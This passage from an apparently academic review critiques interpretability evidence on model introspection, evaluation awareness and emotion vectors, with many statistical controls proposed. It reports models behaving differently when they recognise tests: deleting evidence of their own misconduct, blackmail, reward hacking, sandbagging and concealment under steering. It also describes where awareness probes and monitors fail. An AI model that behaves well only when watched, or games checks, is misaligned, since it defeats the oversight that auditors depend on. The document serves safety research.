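The same kind of control revealed a complete confound in a smaller model. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They measured how far each injection moved the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", both for a question about injected thoughts and for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.006 logits on average. The model's move towards "Yes" therefore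 did not depend on whether the question was about its own activations.

Measuring logits matters because a shift can be hard to see in probabilities. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first turn of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and stopped the injection before asking about them, so the model had to rely on stored activations from that turn. When the prompt also explained how a model might access such information, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. For factual questions with clear answers, the probability changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

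The factual controls are weaker evidence of a specific effect than they appear, because they could miss a shift in logits as large as the one on the injection question. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82, but if a factual question starts with a 0.001% chance of "yes", the same multiplication gives only 0.08%. The chance of "yes" did shift on questions where the model was less certain, by up to 8 points on those without a clear answer and up to 25.8 points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, it shifted more on the confusing questions than on the question about injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so any bias must depend on the direction injected.

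Control questions also need the same framing as the introspection question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts in two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injection caused little bias on most plain factual questions. Inside the models, injection even tended to favour "no" on these questions, which is better evidence than the final answers alone. Lederman and Mahowald then kept the wording of the introspection experiment, including the statement that half the trials would be controls, but changed what it asked about. At one layer and injection strength, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it had hands it could feel, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

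The rate for real injections was higher at that layer. But at many other layers, the injected model was as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as that it had itself. Lederman and Mahowald had earlier interpreted a large difference between these two rates at some layers as evidence that the model had direct access to its internal states. They lost confidence in this interpretation when longer prompts about the model itself also produced few reports, which suggested that prompt length had caused much of the difference.

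The researchers still think the models detect that something was injected, but not what it was. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple". This is consistent with the model detecting unusual activations and then making a default guess.

Macar and colleagues tested whether detection depended only on a single "yes" direction by reversing the injected vector. If it did, a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger a report. But for pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered reports in both directions 23.3% of the time. They also found that the base version of Gemma, before it was trained as an assistant, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

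### Asking where the change is

Hahami and colleagues used a different design, in which a model can't succeed by answering "yes". They injected a concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model for that sentence's number, moving the injection through every position so that a preference for one number couldn't help. With five sentences, Llama-3.1-8B was right about 88% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, compared with 20% by guessing. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer and strength. With ten sentences, the average over all layers and strengths was 16.8%, not far above the 10% expected by chance.

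Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added the option of answering "none". They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and read the answer from the logits of the first output token, so the model could not draw on text it had already written. They averaged the results over six ways of labelling the positions.

| Model | Names the right position | Answers "none" without an injection |
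|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

A bias towards reporting a change can't explain how the models pick the right position, so they must have some information about where the change happened. Replacing the tokens with the concept words, without an injection, gave low accuracy, and injecting random directions of the same length gave accuracy below chance. The comparison with random directions is a little unfair, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and 300 easiest concepts to suit the concept vectors, but didn't do the same for the random directions.

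They also found one or two attention heads in each model that help select the position. Making these heads attend to a different position tended to change the answer to that position. The model may therefore do little more than find the token that stands out and copy its label. Zou and colleagues count detecting such an anomaly as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Even under that generous definition, detecting an anomaly is very different from recognising an experience.

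Nobody can run a localisation test on consciousness, because there is no known right answer. But researchers could repeat the consciousness experiment with questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether the model has hands, keeping the same format and self-referential prompt. The unsteered model should be about as likely to say "yes" to these questions as to the consciousness question, and researchers should compare the changes in logits. If suppressing the deception features increased claims of consciousness much more than claims to have hands, a general bias would be a poor explanation.

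### Words that track activations

Researchers can also test whether the words in a self-report correspond to something measurable inside the model. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked models for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when they process the question "what are you?" In 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, Dadfar counted words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular" and compared the count with the autocorrelation of the activations, which measures how well the size of the activation at one token predicts its size at the next. The correlation was 0.44. In 25 descriptive texts about topics such as roller coasters and knitting, it was 0.05, although these texts contained about nine times as many "loop" words. Dadfar concludes that the words track internal processing only when the model examines itself.

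With 25 texts, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.44. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives p ≈ 0.10, so the data don't establish that the correspondence is specific to self-examination.

Text length could produce the correlation, because the counts are totals and longer runs have room for more of every word. With w for the word count, a for the autocorrelation and l for the length, the correlation that remains after allowing for length is

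r = (r_wa − r_wl r_al) / √[(1 − r_wl²)(1 − r_al²)]

If length had a correlation of 0.3 with both the count of "loop" words and the autocorrelation, controlling for length would reduce the correlation between them only from 0.44 to 0.38. If both correlations with length were 0.65, it would fall to 0.03. Dadfar deliberately omits this correction for "loop", arguing that deeper self-examination produces more text. The longer descriptive texts showed no correlation, but that doesn't rule out an effect of length, because length couldn't produce a correlation among them if they were all about equally long. Length did matter elsewhere in the study. In a Qwen model, a correlation of 0.45 between "resonance" words and another measure fell to −0.04 when that measure was divided by the number of tokens.

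Repetition is an even simpler explanation. A model that keeps writing similar numbered lines will repeat the same words, and its activations may rise and fall more regularly. The word "pull", which is part of the task's format, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as the "loop" words did. Dadfar says that "pull" tracks the dynamics of the output by design, but the "loop" words may do the same. A list of 1,000 numbered observations of a roller coaster would be a better control than an essay about one.

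Dadfar corrected for nine tests, but the five word families and six activation measures in Llama allow 30 pairs. After correction for 30 tests, the "loop" result would just pass at p ≈ 0.04, while the rank-based version, which is less sensitive to extreme runs, would fail at 0.27. Dadfar chose the pairs by their meaning, so correcting for all 30 may be too strict. But significant correlations with words are not unusual in these data, since 16 of 50 tests on control words such as "the" and "system" also reached p < 0.05, where chance would produce two or three.

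The study's steering result has the problem described at the start of this section. Dadfar averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the word "glint" when the model reported "glints" in its own processing, and again when it described light glinting off a lake. Dadfar used the difference between the two averages as a direction for introspection, but it could equally represent the difference between the word's two meanings, or between writing about processing and writing about scenery. In the 70B model, steering under a neutral prompt raised the density of introspective words from 13.84 to 16.59 per 1,000 characters, after Dadfar excluded nine of the 50 steered runs because they had fallen into repetitive loops.

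This outcome is a word count, so an increase could reflect more introspection or only more introspective vocabulary. The direction had almost no effect on the vocabulary of recipes or explanations of photosynthesis, which Dadfar takes as evidence that it targets self-examination. But words such as "shimmer" are so unlikely in those texts that they might not appear even if their logits increased moderately.

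As a better test of the correlation, Dadfar proposes checking whether autocorrelation is higher around the "loop" words than elsewhere in the same run. Researchers could also give the finished text back to the model as someone else's writing and measure the activations again. If the correlation stayed the same, it would come from the text rather than from introspection.

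## Test awareness and emotion features in safety audits

Researchers can check a model's claim that it is being tested, because they set up the test, but nobody can check its claim that it is conscious. Claims about being tested matter to safety auditors, who often stage an opportunity for harm, for example by giving a model emails that it could use for blackmail, and want to know whether it would behave as well in real use. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test may behave worse when it is not being tested.

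A model can represent that it is in a test without mentioning it, and it can mention the test without behaving any differently. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. An auditor who counted remarks would have concluded that test awareness had fallen. (Asking has its own weakness, since the question may give the model the idea.)

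It is harder to establish whether a model acts on this awareness. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes steering three open models towards and away from test awareness. Their safety behaviour changed, but the size and even the direction of the change depended on the model and the task.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a similar experiment on a commercial model before its release. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for features that became more active late in training. On tests of harmful behaviour, several of the largest increases were in features related to fakery. Anthropic selected four features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Fictional content and entities", and added six more about fantasy, illusion or living in a simulation.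 It also built four vectors from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

Anthropic then subtracted each of the 14 vectors at every token while the model worked through 100 staged scenarios:

| Condition | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Over 80% | 0% |
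| One of the 14 vectors suppressed | Fewer with every vector | 0% to 5% with most vectors, 8–9% at most |
| Steering with one of ten random SAE features | Slightly fewer | 0% |

In one scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct while nobody was logging its actions. It refused without steering and didn't mention a test, but it deleted the files when a vector for "testing" was suppressed. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal.

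Other tests showed smaller effects. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression led to misaligned actions in one or a few cases, and on a test about financial crime it led to none. In longer simulated conversations, the strongest vectors increased concerning behaviour well beyond the range for random features. When this happened, the model was mostly following harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals. Anthropic therefore suspects that recognising a test mainly reminds the model of its ethical principles, and found no sign that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

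Chance is unlikely to explain the largest effects, because ten random features, each tested on 100 scenarios, produced no misaligned actions. The random features are a weak control, though. Anthropic gave them the same length as the other SAE features, but didn't standardise the lengths of the four prompt-based vectors, including the one in the file-deletion example. The random features also changed the model's remarks about tests less, so they may simply have disturbed the model less.

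Some of the vectors may also represent more than test awareness. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". A scenario that invites a model to destroy evidence is suspicious both as a piece of writing and as a request. Suppressing the feature could make the model less alert to fraud, and it would then misbehave more often even if its beliefs about being tested stayed the same. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector could combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, but considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to encode ethics. That argument is weaker for the "Fake or suspicious content" feature than for the prompt pairs.

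Anthropic also checked whether four of the features predict the model's behaviour without steering. It sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the features distinguished aligned from misaligned responses only slightly better than chance. Any effect the features have on the model's unsteered behaviour in these scenarios therefore explains little of the variation in it.

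For Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, Anthropic stopped training on prompts that resembled its staged tests, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. It also applied the suppression to tests where the model hadn't mentioned being tested. The vectors again reduced remarks about tests but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua guesses that the new training made the model rely less on thoughts of being tested as a reminder to behave well. However, the suppression may have been too weak, because some remarks remained. Hua suggests steering at several layers until they disappear. A commenter replied that this might only make the model less willing to mention being tested.

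Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Suppression increased deception slightly more than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest.

### The bookshelf vector

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a model with public weights. The results below come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, so the details are less certain than those from the system card.

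The team steered the model at all layers at once in a scenario that tempts it to commit blackmail. Besides vectors that contrast evaluation with deployment, the team tried vectors from contrasts unrelated to testing or ethics. One contrasted "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" with "She placed the book on the top shelf". The model typically committed blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf. When steered towards the top shelf, it never did, and it often remarked on being in an evaluation. The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress test awareness.

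If a vector about shelves can change the blackmail rate this much, a similar change from an evaluation vector doesn't show that the vector's meaning was responsible. The result may also explain why Anthropic's random features had so little effect. Contrasts between sentences produce vectors along which activations naturally vary, and Luo and colleagues found for another behaviour that such vectors can have larger effects than fully random ones. Still, the experiments differed in model, layers and scenario, so the GLM-5 result doesn't show that the Sonnet 4.5 effects were spurious. The team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal models behaving differently in tests, but wants more evidence.

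The bookshelf vector also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned being tested. It may therefore have changed the blackmail rate by changing test awareness. If so, it was a bad control, but the claim that awareness restrains the model could still be true. Alternatively, the vector may have affected the mentions of testing and the blackmail rate separately.

Auditors could compare the evaluation vector with a larger set of unrelated contrasts. Suppose they test 39, and 5 change the blackmail rate at least as much as the evaluation vector does, in either direction. Then p = 6/40 = 0.15, and the evaluation vector's effect isn't unusual. Both directions count because the sign of an unrelated contrast is arbitrary. Auditors could also compare each contrast's effect on awareness with its effect on blackmail. If contrasts that leave awareness unchanged also leave blackmail unchanged, general disturbance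 becomes a less likely explanation.

The most direct control would suppress the evaluation vector in scenarios that the model takes to be real. Suppose suppression raises misaligned actions from 2% to 20% in scenarios that the model recognises as tests. If it also raises them from 10% to 28% in the scenarios taken to be real, the vector is probably weakening good behaviour in general. If the second rate stays at 10%, the case that test awareness explains the increase is much stronger. The Sonnet 4.5 results loosely fit the second pattern, since suppression had no effect on the financial crime test, where the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time. But the financial crime test differs from the others in many other ways.

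The team also tried vectors meant to change what the model thinks a test is for, and early results suggest that they work at least as well. The perceived purpose of a test matters in other models too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from remarks about the user testing the model's boundaries. Qwen3-32B was much more likely to comply with a request after a remark about ability. A vector that suppresses both kinds of awareness could therefore have opposite effects that partly cancel.

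### What awareness probes detect

These controls require auditors to know when a model thinks it is being tested, and the model's remarks are an incomplete guide. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared remarks with activations in six open models. They built an activation direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair describing the same task once as an evaluation and once as a real request. They then measured how well the direction separates benchmark questions from real users' messages using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen benchmark question scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen user message (0.5 is chance). At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

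The same direction was a poor predictor of which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation between the direction's score and a judge's rating of the model's remarks was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the best random direction was a better predictor.

The low correlation is partly a result of how rare the remarks were. If a share p of responses contains a remark, and the direction ranks all of them above the rest, the rank correlation is still only

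maximum correlation = √(3p(1 − p))

The remarks were most common in Olmo3-32B, appearing in 6.1% of responses, so even a perfect direction would reach only about 0.41. In Nemotron3-49B they appeared in 0.17% of responses, and the maximum is about 0.07. Comparing against the random baseline is therefore more informative, and it suggests that the direction carries little information about these remarks in most of the models.

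Heidari and colleagues nevertheless found that steering with the direction made models mention tests more than they did without steering, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The prompt pairs differ in words such as "evaluator", so part of the increase may have come from the direction raising the logits of words about testing.

A direction can also detect a test without controlling the behaviour that worries auditors. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that detected evaluation framing with an AUROC of about 0.81 but did not detect deliberate underperformance.

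Some probes may recognise only the format of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned artificial details or formatting, such as multiple-choice options. In the largest models this share fell to about 60%, while the share that involved remembering a benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. In a small model, a feature that detects lettered options would look like test awareness, just as a feature that detects the word "wait" can look like self-correction.

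Singh and Chaudhary then rewrote prompts to remove such cues and steered the model against test awareness. Together, these changes turned 70.5% of "evaluation" answers into "deployment" answers, compared with 48.2% for rewriting alone and 27.0% for steering alone. They call this a behavioural flip rate, but it measures only how the model classifies the prompt. With two possible answers, a model disrupted enough to answer at random would also flip about half the time.

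*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in agentic scenarios, where a model acts through tools, test awareness depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the surrounding scenario looks. Auditors who add realistic details to an implausible task may therefore do little to reduce test awareness.

### Models with a known sign of awareness

Researchers can check a probe by training a model to give a visible sign whenever it recognises a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write type hints, optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in real use. Adding a steering vector made the model write code as it would in real use, which shows that steering can work when researchers know what the model should do.

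Donnelly and colleagues built a version that isn't limited to code. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about fictional models that add the symbol § to an answer when they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the model's remarks about tests and about the symbol. The table shows how often it wrote § after a prompt told it that it was one of these models:

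| Prompts | No further change | Told it is an evaluation | Told it isn't an evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

A sentence in the prompt almost eliminated the § symbol, while steering left it on most exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues built the vector from the original model, in which § had nothing to do with tests, so steering probably didn't reduce the symbol's use by acting directly on its logit. But auditors who steered this model on exam questions and assumed that it no longer recognised them would usually be wrong.

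Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote it. They tested ten linear probes and readouts from two other tools, the Jacobian Lens and Activation Oracles. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation will eventually promote, and Activation Oracles are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. Across four datasets, the best version of each method had a median AUROC of 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for Activation Oracles. On one dataset, all three were close to chance.

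Testing on only one dataset could have led to a very different conclusion. One probe scored 0.93 on a set of reasoning problems called BBH, but between 0.44 and 0.49 on the other three datasets. The BBH prompts started with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on prompts that look like exam questions, and rarely on harmful requests unless the prompt announced an evaluation. It also had a slight negative correlation with the original model's remarks about suspicious intent. The poor results are good evidence that current probes can miss a model's recognition of ordinary test questions, but weaker evidence that they would miss the suspicion a staged blackmail scenario might arouse.

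### Separating test awareness from refusal

Anthropic's worry that a vector might combine test awareness with good behaviour was justified in at least one other model. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity differs between sentences that mention a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average activity in the other sentences. Before this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on which of four models was used. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

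In QwQ-32B, the same intervention also made the model refuse harmful requests less often. It could do this by three routes:

1. The model no longer writes sentences about being tested, so its later reasoning can't respond to them.
2. The model becomes less aware of the test, whether or not it would have mentioned it.
3. The neurons also write along a direction that promotes refusal, so fixing them weakens refusal directly.

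Feng and colleagues isolated the direct effect on refusal with a second intervention. They projected the refusal direction out of the change that the first intervention makes to each MLP block's output, so the output along that direction stays the same as without the intervention. Remarks about tests stayed rare under this version, but the model recovered about half of its lost refusals. The other half must have a different cause, and responses that had never mentioned a test accounted for most of it:

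| Source of the drop in refusals | Share of the drop |
|---|---|
| The change along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Other changes, in responses that originally mentioned a test | 4–10% |
| Other changes, in responses that did not | 39–47% |

The small middle share suggests that the sentences about tests had little effect on refusal, although the share is small partly because few responses contained such a sentence. When Feng and colleagues changed a smaller set of neurons, these sentences became much rarer but refusals hardly changed, which is further evidence that the sentences had little effect.

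The 39–47% is an upper limit on what unstated awareness could explain in those responses, because it includes any other disturbance the intervention caused. The share for the refusal direction is also uncertain because it fell as low as 35% when Feng and colleagues used a single direction from one layer, and a model may have other directions that promote refusal.

For safety audits, this is an example of a confound that a random control can't reveal. The chosen neurons had larger effects than the random ones on both measures because they affect both test awareness and refusal. An auditor who measured only the drop in refusals would attribute all of it to lost awareness, when about half had a more direct cause. The experiments on Claude and GLM-5 would benefit from also projecting out a direction for good behaviour, as Feng and colleagues did.

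### Emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview

The same problem of interpretation arises with vectors named after emotions. Anthropic built vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about characters feeling those emotions. It found that the vectors' activation predicted which of 64 activities the model preferred, and that steering with the vectors changed its preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applied the method to misbehaviour.

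The findings seem to conflict, as Peiris (2026) noted in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. When Anthropic steered the model during tasks that allowed destructive actions, steering towards positive emotions increased those actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, lists "peaceful" and "relaxed" among the harmful vectors, and frustration and paranoia among the protective ones. But when Anthropic recorded activations during tasks that the model kept failing, the vector for a negative emotion, "desperation", rose before the model resorted to reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work. The vector fell once the model had found a shortcut.

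Peiris suggests that the vectors track situations and only look like emotions because people describe situations in emotional language. "Desperation" would activate when a model has no way forward, and "satisfaction" when it has a clear plan, even if neither emotion had any influence. In one episode, desperation rose as the model tried to prove something unprovable, then fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Hope and satisfaction rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that these emotions would be out of place there because the model had achieved nothing.

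This argument is weaker than it looks, because people are often satisfied with wrong proofs. Satisfaction would be surprising only if the model also represented the proof as wrong. The two main findings are also compatible, since unpleasant emotions can have different effects. The same person can be careful out of fear and cheat out of desperation. The findings also concern different behaviours, and one comes from steering while the other comes from recorded activations. There is steering evidence on desperation for Sonnet 4.5, where adding the desperation vector increased reward hacking. Peiris objects that the model's text showed no desperation, but a vector can affect decisions without affecting tone.

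A better reason to doubt the emotional labels is that vectors for "perfectionist" and other careful personalities also reduced destructive actions. According to the card, these vectors and those for negative emotions increase deliberation, while those for positive emotions reduce it. The amount of reasoning may therefore explain the effect, whatever the vectors represent. Researchers could test this by steering only while the model reads the task, then supplying the same written reasoning in every condition. If the difference in destructive actions disappears, the vectors affected actions through the reasoning text.

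Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. The published analyses of those episodes found active SAE features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but didn't report the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were inactive during those episodes, auditors who monitored only emotions would miss the behaviour. But this finding wouldn't show what causes reward hacking.

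Stories that separate emotion from situation would address the disagreement more directly. Researchers could write about a calm character with no options left and a desperate character with several, then measure the "desperation" vector on both. If it is more active for the calm character, it mainly tracks the lack of options. They could also build one vector for desperation with the options held fixed and another for the lack of options with the emotion held fixed, then test which one increases reward hacking when both are scaled to affect unrelated text equally.

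Anthropic's audits still infer what models know from their activations. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. Activity in a transgression feature would show that this information is present, but the feature might also respond to any risky command. Auditors could compare the feature's activity when the user has forbidden a command, such as deleting a directory, with its activity when the user has asked for the same command.
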